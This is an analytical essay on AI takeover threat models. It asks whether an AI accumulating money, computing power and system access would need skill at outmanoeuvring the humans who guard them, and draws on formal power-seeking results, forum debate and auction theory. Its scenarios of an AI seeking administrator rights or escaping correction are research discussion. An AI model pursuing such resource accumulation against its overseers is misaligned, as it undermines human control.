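# Whether acquiring contested resources itself requires adversarial strategic skill

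## The accumulation strategy and the objection to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world, or of enough of it to settle its future, despite human resistance. Most of the worry concerns agents, which are systems that pursue goals by choosing actions based on some picture of the world. An agent could follow a takeover plan, a worked-out sequence of steps for gaining control. Or it could follow the accumulation strategy, which is to gather things that are useful for nearly any purpose, such as money, computing power and access to other people's systems, and decide later how to use them. This strategy supposedly needs less foresight than a takeover plan. If it does, AI systems could become dangerous with more modest abilities than the grand plans of fiction would require.

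Other people also want money and computing power, and owners guard access to them. Getting these resources may therefore take the same skill at handling opponents that the accumulation strategy was meant to do without.

### Why gather resources first

The idea that very different AI systems would seek the same resources goes back at least to the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later gave the example of a chess robot whose one goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and with some money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. So it acquires two subgoals, more computing power and more money, that aren't specific to chess. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an AI that proves theorems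 would acquire much the same subgoals, since it could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs. Certain subgoals help with a wide variety of final goals, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. Formal models express a similar idea as POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do, on average, over many possible goals.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a simple reason to expect the pattern: resources only add to what an agent can do, so having them never hurts. An agent with no use for a spare server, for example, can leave it idle.

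The other half of the strategy, deciding later, appears most clearly in a proposal about what humans should do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could probably find an analogous one that wins them a similar amount of "flexible" influence. People can decide later how to use flexible influence, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that has not yet worked out a plan is in a comparable position.

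Deferring the decision does not remove all need to look ahead, because the agent must still choose which resources to gather. Sometimes one option is clearly better than another for almost any purpose, but often it is not. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power unless one also knows the agent's goals. An agent choosing between a large sum of money and a well-placed official's trust, for example, has to consider what it would do with each, which requires some of the planning it had deferred.

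The usefulness of resources also doesn't show that an AI would pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims: that something would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare matter too. The dispute over accumulation assumes that the agent does pursue resources, and is about what it would need to get them.

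With that granted, the argument for the accumulation strategy runs roughly as follows.

1. Money, computing power and access would help an agent toward almost any long-term goal.
2. The agent can therefore see that more of them is better than less before it has worked out what to do with them.
3. It can gather them in small steps, and find out fairly soon whether each step paid.
4. A takeover plan offers no such quick feedback. To choose one well, the agent must foresee a long chain of events, including what people will do to stop it.
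5. Once the agent holds enough resources, a takeover plan becomes easier to make, or unnecessary.
6. So an agent with too little foresight for a takeover plan could still work its way into a position to take over.

The objection grants the first premise and attacks the supposed saving.

1. In the amounts that matter, someone else already holds, wants or guards most of these resources.
2. Those people and organisations respond to attempts to get them. They outbid, haggle, refuse or tighten security.
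3. To go on gaining against parties who respond, an agent must predict them and plan around their replies.
4. The need to predict and plan around human resistance is a large part of what made a takeover plan hard.
5. So gathering resources first saves little of the foresight, or none.

Omohundro's account already contained the basis for the objection. In that account, when others have resources, a system will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Each of these methods involves someone who can resist, or at least refuse.

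The foresight an observer needs to predict an outcome also differs from the foresight an agent needs to bring it about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a powerful AI to a chess program far stronger than its human opponent. The human cannot predict the program's next move but can predict with confidence who will win. Similarly, they suggest, people can expect a capable system to amass resources without knowing how it will do so. This comparison concerns what people can predict, and it does not show that the system itself needs less foresight. The chess program still wins by considering the replies to its moves, which is the ability in dispute.

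### What "less foresight" could mean

At least three different savings hide in the phrase, and an activity can offer one of them without the others.

One is a shorter planning horizon. An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it must foresee consequences to choose well now. A forester planting oaks needs a horizon of many decades, but this long-range planning involves no opponent, because oaks don't change how they grow to counter the forester's plans.

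Another is less opponent modelling, which means forming and using beliefs about what particular other agents know, want and will do. A penalty kick in football has a very short horizon, about a second, but most of the kicker's problem is guessing which way the goalkeeper will dive.

Tasks also differ in how far mistakes can be tolerated. An electrician working on a live cable looks only moments ahead and faces no opponent, but a single mistake could be fatal. A street trader who sets the price of umbrellas too high on Monday can lower it on Tuesday. People call both the electrician's care and the forester's patience foresight, though an agent could easily have one without the other.

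There is a good case that accumulation requires a shorter planning horizon than a takeover plan, and a fairly good case that it tolerates mistakes better. An agent that earns a little each week does not need to plan ten years ahead, and it can survive a bad week. The case that accumulation requires less opponent modelling is much weaker, because deciding later how to spend the money does not make a rival bidder easier to predict today. The objection is therefore strongest with respect to adversarial strategic skill, the ability to do well against agents who adapt to you, which combines opponent modelling with planning. Both sides could be partly right if accumulation needs a shorter horizon but nearly as much skill at predicting other people.

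### When a resource is contested

A resource is contested if somebody else also wants or guards it, and its holder or rivals change what they do in response to an attempt to get it. The objection applies to a given resource only if they respond in this way.

If nobody adapts to what the agent does, the agent faces a fixed obstacle. Fixed obstacles can be formidable, like a mountain over an ore deposit or a difficult licensing exam with the same pass mark for everybody. But what the agent learns about a fixed obstacle stays useful, while its knowledge of an adaptive opponent becomes outdated, partly because the opponent responds when the agent uses it. For example, a login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords is a fixed obstacle because it applies the same rule every time, but an administrator who reads the log the next morning and moves the valuable files elsewhere is an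 adaptive opponent.

An advantage can even become a handicap when other agents are involved. A post on the AI Impacts blog notes that being less capable sometimes benefits a creature that others have to trust, though it never seems to benefit one that is alone in the universe. A client might prefer a human accountant to a very capable AI, for example, if the client is sure that the human couldn't hack the accounts but isn't sure about the AI. So the people who control a resource may respond to what an agent could do, before it has attempted anything.

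Opponents come in three kinds: competitors, who want the same resource; counterparties, who trade it and want good terms; and gatekeepers, who decide who may have it. One organisation can fill more than one role. For example, a company that rents out computers is a counterparty when it sets a price and a gatekeeper when it checks who the customer is.

An agent that rents one server at list price is not acquiring a contested resource. Its order is one of very many, no other customer notices, and nobody changes what they do in response. If the agent tried to rent half the provider's machines, the provider might ration them, raise the price or ask questions. Whether a resource is contested therefore depends on how much of it the agent tries to acquire, as well as on the resource itself. Renting at list price is easy for an agent with money, but it first has to compete for that money.

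Suppose the agent earns the money by freelancing and bids against others for a contract. Its competitors may cut their prices, and the client may play the bidders off against one another. The important quantity is the agent's edge, which is its expected gain per attempt after costs and after rivals have responded. An invented example shows how much those responses can matter. A job pays $500 and costs the agent $300 to do, each bid costs $20 to prepare, and the agent wins one bid in four. Its expected gain is a quarter of $200, less $20, or $30 per bid. If rivals then lower their prices and the agent wins only one bid in ten, its expected gain falls to a tenth of $200, less $20, or zero. If the agent cuts its own price to $400 and wins one bid in four again, it makes an average of $5 per bid.

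How much opponent modelling this takes is not obvious. An agent that always bids slightly under the last winning price is exploitable, because a rival who works out the pattern can bid slightly lower. But the agent may not have to study each rival to avoid this. In some contests, it can do tolerably well against any opponent by playing its part in an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mistakes also matter less in freelancing, where a lost bid costs $20 and there will be another job tomorrow.

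An agent that wants administrator rights from a wary owner has few of these advantages. The owner has no need to make a deal and may treat the request itself as evidence of bad intent. The agent has to judge what the owner already suspects, what would count as a good reason for asking, and who else the owner will talk to. If it misjudges, it can lose the access it already had as well as the access it wanted. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives, as an example of an easy correction, a lab that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An agent in that position cannot learn from its mistake and try again, so a gatekeeper can remove both the agent's room for error and its reduced need to model opponents.

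The objection is therefore nearly irrelevant for the single server, uncertain for the contract, and strong for the administrator rights. An agent that could rely entirely on transactions like the one for the server would avoid the objection, but it is hard to see how such an agent would accumulate much.

### Resource acquisition as a strategic skill

Some writers treat gathering resources as a strategic ability in its own right. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an early 2025 post by the user benwr on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Benwr finds the relevant skills in world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. According to the post, these skills currently include predicting the world, especially individual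 people and groups; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building; and "robust planning and resource acquisition on the scale of years". Benwr does not expect existential risk from AI agents until they at least match humans at all of these skills.

If that list is right, the objection mostly succeeds, because the list groups acquiring resources with predicting people, over a horizon of years rather than weeks. But benwr offers the list as a description and does not argue for each item. These abilities may occur together in successful executives without depending on each other, and an AI could have them in very different proportions. The post itself allows for such uneven systems, noting that an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a human who can. Perhaps an agent could hire negotiators in the same way. It would then have to choose them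 and notice if they were cheating it, so it would still have to deal with opponents, though some would be different ones.

A commenter on the post, who also wrote *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, instead imagines building a small agent on a laptop, with goals that conflict with human interests and no enforced limits on what it can do. It has little money and achieves little with it. The commenter assumes that humanity has not yet lost, and guesses that good strategic reasoning would give an AI only a limited advantage at first, especially since the humans around it would be using other AI systems.

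benwr replies that the definition concerns action in a real situation, not skill at reasoning. An AI confined to a simulation, with no way to affect the outside world, has no strategic power, however clever it is. The agent on the laptop counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter then agrees that a system with better-than-human strategy and, say, $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

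The reply is consistent, but it makes the definition awkward to use here, because resources become a condition of strategic power while acquiring them remains one of the skills that make it up. The accumulation question concerns both. It is whether the agent on the laptop can get from its small balance to the $10 billion, and what skills it would need to do so. The exchange also suggests that if an able agent with little money can do little, most takeover plans, even a clever planner's, include a period of accumulation.

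Another commenter worried that the threshold rises as better AI tools make humans harder to surpass. The same concern applies to contested resources generally, because the skill an agent needs depends on how capable the rival bidders and guards are, and both may improve. But benwr thinks many such improvements would become available to AI systems too.

### What evidence would favour each side

Contests that agents win with simple rules, without considering who their rivals are, would be evidence for the accumulation strategy. So would firms that grew large under managers no better than average at predicting competitors. The strongest evidence would be AI agents that are poor at modelling opponents but still increase their holdings when rivals, suppliers and customers are free to respond, and keep increasing them after those parties have adjusted.

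The objection would be stronger if profits shrank once competitors reacted, or if returns varied with skill at predicting particular opponents. It would also be stronger if AI agents did the underlying work competently but still lost money because customers talked them into discounts or gatekeepers shut them out.

Much of the evidence that looks relevant would favour neither side. An agent may prosper because it started rich, was lucky for a month, or traded in a simulation where prices never react to what it buys. Success of this kind doesn't show whether the agent could have kept an edge against people trying to take it away.

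## What formal models of power-seeking assume about other agents

Mathematical work on power-seeking gives good support to one half of the accumulation strategy, the claim that resources such as money and access help with almost any goal. It is much less informative about how hard those resources are to get, because the simplest models contain no other agents, and later ones hold the other agents' strategies fixed while the agent works out its best response.

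### POWER for an agent on its own

The usual definition of POWER comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed rule that gives the chance of each next state once the agent has acted. A reward function R gives every state a number and stands in for the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: the agent multiplies a reward by γ for every step it has to wait. Let V(s, R) be the largest discounted total of rewards that any policy, meaning any way of choosing actions, could bring from state s onward. Then:

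POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

POWER is averaged over many reward functions because the agent's goal is open, as it is for an agent that gathers resources first and chooses a goal later. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts total reward into a rate per step, so an agent that would receive a reward of 1 at every step has a POWER of 1.

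Suppose an agent must choose between a voucher for one shop and cash that two other shops accept, and must stay permanently in whichever shop it enters. Each shop's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With the voucher, the agent's reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. With cash, the agent can compare two shops and enter the better one, whose reward averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. If ten shops accepted cash, its POWER would be 10/11. In an abstract example, Turner and colleagues get the same values, 1/2 for a state with no exit and 2/3 for a state with two places to settle.

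The main theorems do not depend on rewards being spread evenly. Any three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the three shops in six ways. The voucher shop gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the cash shops gets it in the other four. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up should therefore take the cash in four cases out of six. In general, if one choice offers a copy of everything that another offers, and perhaps more, then the first choice is best under at least as many of these reward assignments as the second. This is precisely what it means to say that keeping options open "tends" to be the best policy.

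Nobody in this example wants the agent's cash. The shops do not raise their prices when they see a customer who could go elsewhere, and no other shopper tries to get the money first. The example shows why an agent would rather have cash than a voucher but does not explain how the agent would get cash from someone who wants to keep it.

A Markov decision process can include enemies in a limited sense. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the video game Pac-Man but vary its scoring. They prove that an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will usually avoid an immediate death, because death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of other places to end up. The ghosts chase the player according to fixed rules, and they don't learn how a particular player tends to escape or change their route in response.

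POWER also assumes that the agent chooses the best possible policy. V(s, R) is the largest total reward that any policy could bring, so an agent that plans badly has the same POWER as one that plans well in the same state. This is reasonable for a measure of opportunity, but the dispute over accumulation is about how much foresight an agent needs to use its opportunities, and the definition assumes the agent has all the foresight it needs. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in most real tasks cannot see the whole situation and that learned policies are rarely the best possible, though they expect their key conclusions to carry over.

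The earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar limit. As Tarsney describes it, the agent divides its resources among separate regions, and set rules determine how the resources it spends at one step produce new ones at the next. In *New paper* (2015), an announcement of the work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws the implication that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking the resources by force or other means. To compare these options, an agent needs to know what it would gain by force, which depends on how the owners would defend themselves. A model with set rules can include that gain as a number, but an agent outside the model would have to estimate it through opponent modelling.

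Turner and colleagues end by going well beyond the case of a lone agent. They conjecture that agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but add that nobody yet understands formally if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Thorstad objects that they move from keeping options open to accumulating resources at others' expense without extended argument. That argument requires a model that includes other agents.

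### POWER against other players

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner as mentor, provided one. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, considers a game in which each player first receives a private goal at random. All the players then choose their actions at the same time, and each player's reward depends on what everyone did. A strategy specifies how a player acts for each goal it might have, and may include an element of chance. Write σ for a full list of strategies, one per player. The POWER of player i is then:

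POWERᵢ(σ) = the average over t of [the maximum over a of f(t, a, σ)]

Here t is the goal player i receives, a is an action it could take, and f is the reward it can expect from that action if the other players keep to σ. So POWER is now the best reward a player can expect given the strategies of the other players.

The post illustrates this with a team project. A team member has the most POWER if the teammates carry out every instruction, the least if they sabotage everything, and something in between if they have aims of their own. The team member's ability is the same in all three cases, so the difference in POWER comes from the teammates.

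In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is a loss to the rest. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when σ is an equilibrium.

1. A player's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy it is actually using. So each player's POWER is at least its actual expected reward.
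2. The actual expected rewards add up to c, because the game is constant-sum. So the POWERs add up to at least c.
3. The two totals match only if no player's POWER exceeds its actual reward, which means that every player is already making its best reply for every goal it might have. That is the definition of an equilibrium in these games.

The gap between the total POWER and c therefore measures how much reward the players forgo, counting each player separately. The game of matching pennies shows where the gap comes from. The agent and a rival each show a coin. If the coins match, the rival pays the agent 1, and otherwise the agent pays the rival 1, so the rewards always add up to zero.

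| Agent's strategy | Rival's strategy | Agent's POWER | Rival's POWER | Agent's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes evenly | Mixes evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixes evenly | Always heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both players mix heads and tails evenly, neither can do better by changing strategy, and their POWERs add up to zero, as the theorem requires. If the rival always plays heads and the agent still mixes evenly, the agent's POWER rises to 1 because it could win every round by playing heads too. The rival's POWER stays at 0 because no strategy can average more than 0 against an even mix.

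The agent in the second row has the highest POWER the game allows, but it wins nothing on average. Only a player who has noticed the rival's habit can get the 1. Noticing is easy here, because a rival who mixed evenly would play five heads in a row only once in 32 attempts. If the rival played heads 60 per cent of the time, the agent's POWER would be 0.2, and it would have to watch many more rounds to tell the habit from luck.

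In the third row, the agent has noticed that the rival keeps playing heads and is winning, but its own play has become predictable. The rival's POWER rises from 0 to 1 because it could now switch to tails and beat the agent every round until the agent notices. POWER compares each player's options while holding the other players' strategies fixed, so it measures what an agent could gain before its rivals respond. An agent can therefore have high POWER without having an edge, which is the advantage that remains after its rivals have responded.

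Stavrianos gives chess between two beginners as another case. Each has the power to win, because the best reply to a beginner's play wins easily, but neither knows what that reply is. If someone used the players' POWER to measure the skill that chess requires, two beginners would score as high as any two players could.

In a comment on the LessWrong post by midco and TurnTrout (2021), adamShimi at first found the theorem rather obvious, since the better one side plays, the less room the other has to get what it wants. adamShimi then noted that the new definition of power, unlike the original, more or less requires finding out what the other players will actually do, which adds a complex problem of "inferring strategies". The theorem deals with part of this problem by singling out equilibria, but it doesn't explain how a player would discover that its opponents are away from equilibrium, or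 in which direction.

Turner replied that the first idea had been to define power as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of the other players. A player could work out that power from the rules of the game alone, without any beliefs about the particular opponents. Turner decided that this wasn't quite right and settled on a definition that takes the others' actual strategies as given. This makes sense for describing a situation from outside, since an agent surrounded by careless people has more opportunities. But under this definition, the agent itself also needs to know about the other people.

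Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that the players have more POWER in total the worse they all play, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner saw no problem with the implication, because better players are less exploitable and so leave less POWER for one another. This suggests that the easy gains from accumulating resources shrink as the other parties become more careful. An agent that did well against careless owners may therefore have learned little about how it would do against careful ones.

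Both the theorem and the definition assume that players act at the same moment, which leaves out the advantage a player in a real contest can gain by committing first. Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can force the other to swerve by convincing them that their own steering wheel is gone. Turner treated such manoeuvres as out of scope, but they are common in bargaining, where a buyer may announce a final offer before the seller can.

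Most dealings over resources aren't constant-sum either. A company that rents out a server and the customer who rents it both expect to gain. Two freelancers who want the same contract come close to constant-sum, since only one can have it. Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as if the others obeyed it, and proposes that real cases lie between this extreme and the constant-sum one. When a commenter asked whether gaining POWER reduces others' POWER outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture. So the theorem applies best to competitors and less well to counterparties, who can lose out by driving the agent away.

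### A human who stands still

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran simulations that put two agents on a grid and measured how far one agent's POWER comes at the expense of the other's. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes the largest of these simulations. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI.

1. The researchers pick a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
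2. The human learns its best policy while the AI moves about at random, as if it were part of nature.
3. The researchers freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns its own best policy against it.
4. After repeating this for many pairs of reward functions, they calculate how well each agent does, on average, from each arrangement of the two on the grid.

The fourth step gives the two agents' POWERs. The human's POWER measures how well the human does alongside a capable AI while using a policy from before the AI had learned anything. The human could therefore do better with a different policy.

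The first grid was 3 × 3, and each agent could stand in any of the nine cells, giving 81 joint states. The agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. But each joint state had its own reward for each agent, so when one agent moved, the rewards within the other's reach changed.

When the researchers gave both agents the same reward function, the two agents' POWERs were identical in every joint state. The human's POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). The AI had the same goal and more skill, so it made better use of the central position than the human did.

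When the reward functions were statistically independent, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs fell to about −0.5. The human now did best when it held the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo then made the reward functions identical some of the time and independent the rest. The correlation between the reward functions had to reach about 0.2 before the agents' POWERs stopped being opposed.

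This supports an important part of the objection, that two agents can end up wanting to limit each other's options even when their goals don't conflict. If the pattern holds more widely, an AI that gathers resources for a harmless private purpose can expect other parties to have reasons to resist, and more of the resources it wants will be contested.

The second grid was a maze of 31 cells, and the agents' goals were always independent. Harris and Suo compared short-sighted agents, with a γ of 0.1, and far-sighted ones, with a γ of 0.99. At 0.1, a reward ten steps away has one ten-billionth of the weight of an immediate one, and at 0.99 it has about nine-tenths. They tested each γ twice, first letting the agents share a cell (961 joint states) and then forbidding it (930). The correlations between the agents' POWERs were as follows.

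| | Overlap allowed | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on overlapping brought the short-sighted agents' interests slightly closer together. Each loses a move when the other stands next to it, so both do better at a distance. The ban pushed the far-sighted agents' interests further apart, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the states where the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the way out.

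The option to block appeared fairly suddenly when the researchers raised γ somewhere above 0.9. Below that, the AI gained no visible advantage from standing near the corridor. This weakens the claim that accumulation needs only a short planning horizon, since the most valuable contested position in the maze had no value to an agent that cared only about the next few steps. But γ measures how much an agent cares about later rewards, not how well it can foresee them. All the agents in these simulations computed their policies exactly, so the experiment did not include a patient agent with poor foresight, which could want what the corridor offers and fail to see how to get it.

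The AI also had a perfect model of its opponent. While it learned, the human's policy was a fixed part of its environment, so it could try replies until it found the best one. Its POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, and Harris and Suo think this is because it could exploit the human's policy so efficiently. The human never learned that the AI had become capable, whereas a real person would presumably stay out of that corridor after being trapped once.

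Because the human's policy is frozen, the human is a fixed obstacle, and the cells of this maze are not contested resources. On the small grid, the policy is a list of 81 moves, one for each joint state. An AI that had to learn the list by watching could fill it in one entry at a time, and every entry would stay correct. If the human were also learning, the early entries might be wrong by the time the AI reached the last.

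Harris and Suo hold the human's policy fixed partly because a game in which both agents learn in response to each other may have several equilibria, and then an agent's POWER would have no single value. They also assume that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people do that people would seem to be standing still. If the difference in speed is large enough, that could be a fair approximation. But it assumes that the AI already has a decisive advantage over its opponent, while the accumulation strategy is supposed to work for an AI that doesn't have one yet.

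In early tests, the researchers also found that a human who had practised beside an AI with a fixed routine was usually easier to exploit afterwards than one who had practised beside an AI that moved at random. They describe their findings as examples, not a systematic study, and mention this one only informally. Still, it suggests that how much an AI can take depends on what its opponents have learned to expect, even if they can no longer learn.

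Later work also assumes a known opponent. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems should aim to increase a measure of human power. Its algorithms either calculate the measure by working backward from the end of a situation or approximate it by letting several simulated agents learn together. Both methods start from a given model of the world, which has to include how any people in it behave.

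### How much the results predict when others resist

Tarsney's more general framework replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choice and others on chance. An agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about with greater probability. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power may widen the range in every direction, although this is somewhat idealised. If it does, an agent with almost any goal would accept at least a small risk to get it.

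How much risk the agent should accept depends on the probabilities in the decision tree, which are given from the start. If the agent could ask an administrator for wider access, the tree would treat the answer as a chance event with, say, a 70 per cent probability of a yes, 25 per cent of a no, and 5 per cent that the administrator becomes suspicious and cuts the agent off. Given these numbers, the agent needs only arithmetic to choose well. Most of the difficulty of dealing with the administrator is in estimating the probabilities, which may change after the first request.

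Tarsney also leaves open how far one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. In one example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that anyone who named a topping would get it, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Tarsney finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and will not give way, but does not work out the conditions. Like Stavrianos's example of obedient teammates, this one assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. If one friend kept ordering a topping the others disliked, they might become less deferential.

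Thorstad's objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues mostly concern what an AI would want, but two of them bear on contested resources. One is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. With enough of these states, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering Dreamland. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike, but then it is no longer clear why the number of options should matter so much elsewhere. The theorems rank choices by how many options they offer, regardless of whether anyone else wants them, so they give an agent no special reason to fight over a guarded resource if it can find as many options without competition.

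The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad cites, raises the other objection, that disempowering people might close off options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent that lives by trade faces this problem in practice. If it ruins its suppliers and customers, it may hold more of today's resources but have nobody left to make more or to buy what it sells.

These models also differ from trained AI systems. On his website, Turner has added a note above Stavrianos's post warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. Rewards during training shape how a system behaves, but they don't necessarily become its goal. A system rewarded for profitable trades would therefore not automatically look for the most profitable reply to each rival. It might have learned habits that worked against the rivals it met in training but could fail against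 new ones.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any goal would make such power attractive. It may predict relatively little about agents in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. An agent that still has to bid for contracts and ask administrators for access is in the second situation. Whether it should try for more power depends largely on how the other parties would respond, which the models take as given.

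## Contests that can be won without modelling rivals

In some contests, one strategy is best, or at least safe, whatever the others do, so an agent can follow it without any beliefs about its rivals. These contests are the main theoretical case against the objection.

### Markets too large to influence

A person buying flour looks at the price and decides how much to buy, without considering how the mills will react. Economists call this price-taking. It makes sense when the buyer is too small to affect the price.

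A buyer's influence over the price can shrink very quickly as a market grows. Suppose a provider has five hours of computing time for each of its customers. Each customer values the first moments at a rate of $10 an hour, and the value of extra time falls steadily to zero after ten hours. If they all order honestly, the time sells out at $5 an hour and each customer buys five hours. Each pays $25 for time it values at $37.50, a gain of $12.50. Suppose instead that one customer understates its demand to lower the price, while the rest order honestly. With two customers, the best understatement lowers the price to $3.33 and raises that customer's gain by a third. With ten customers it raises the gain by about 1 per cent, and with a hundred by about 0.01 per cent.

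Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved a more general version. Consumers can usually gain a little by placing dishonest orders to manipulate the price, but this gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. The proof assumes either that the new consumers are copies of the old ones or that the growing economy approaches one in which small changes don't make equilibrium prices jump. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, apply the same idea to systems that assign places or match people, where price-like statistics replace prices. They recommend designs in which honesty is approximately the best policy once enough people take part.

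For an agent buying computing time or ordinary supplies, this removes most of the need to model opponents, but it doesn't provide a profit. A price-taker gains only if what it buys is worth more to it than the price, and to grow richer it has to do something with its purchases that other people will pay for. It can also ignore others only while it remains a small buyer. If it succeeds in accumulating resources, it will eventually resemble one of the two customers in the example more than one of the hundred.

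### Second-price auctions

A suitable auction can remove the need to study rivals, even when there is only one. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. To see why, let v be the item's worth to the bidder and r the highest bid from anyone else.

1. Suppose the bidder bids less than v. This changes the result only if r lies between its bid and v. The bidder then misses an item it could have bought for r, which is less than the item is worth to it.
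2. Suppose it bids more than v. This changes the result only if r lies between v and its bid. The bidder then wins and pays r, which is more than the item is worth to it.
3. For any other r, the bidder wins or loses just as it would have with an honest bid, and if it wins it pays the same price, r. So the honest bid never does worse, whatever the rivals do.

Suppose a bidder with a value of 80 faces one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both bid honestly. The bidder wins 80 per cent of the time and pays 40 on average when it does, so its expected profit is 0.8 × (80 − 40), or 32. If it bid 60 instead, it would win 60 per cent of the time at an average price of 30, for an expected profit of 30. If it bid 100, it would always win and pay 50 on average, so its expected profit would also be 30.

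An auction in which bidders call out rising prices works in much the same way. Lucking-Reiley recounts the economist William Vickrey's result that each bidder should stay in until the price reaches the most it is willing to pay, and then drop out. By contrast, when the winner of an auction pays its own bid, no bidding rule is best against all rivals.

The agent can bid perfectly in all these auctions without knowing anything about its rivals, but its expected profit depends on them. That profit falls from 32 with one rival to about 17 with two of the same kind and about 1 with nine. To decide which auctions are worth entering, the agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of who else will turn up.

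The bidder must also know its own value, and an agent that accumulates resources before deciding how to use them may not know what they are worth to it. If it plans to resell, the value is whatever other people will pay later, so it has to think about other people again. A seller can also defeat the rule's protection by cheating. A seller who sees the bid of 80 and enters a false bid of 79 takes nearly all the bidder's profit. An agent that suspects this has to judge whether the seller is honest, even though it doesn't have to predict its competitors.

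### Guarantees against one opponent

Some contests have no single best action but still offer a guarantee. This can happen in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose a thief can try one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth 3 and 1. A guard can watch only one of them, and the thief gets nothing from a guarded warehouse. If the thief always tries the richer one, the guard will learn to wait there. If the thief instead picks at random, trying the richer one a quarter of the time, the average haul is 0.75 whichever warehouse the guard watches.

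| Guard watches | Thief's expected gain |
|---|---|
| The richer warehouse | 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 |
| The poorer warehouse | 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 |

The thief's expected take is now 3/4 whatever the guard does, even if the guard knows the odds. The guard can hold the thief to 3/4 by watching the richer warehouse three-quarters of the time. These two strategies form an equilibrium, and 3/4 is the value of the game.

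In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. At equilibrium, the opponent is already making its best reply, which is the worst one for the player, so any other reply leaves the player at least as well off. The player can therefore work out its strategy from the rules and payoffs alone.

The thief's guarantee has value because the rules favour the thief. In an even game such as matching pennies, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that the player will not lose on average. Any average gain must come from the opponent's mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy may gain nothing from them. Choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, for example, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does.

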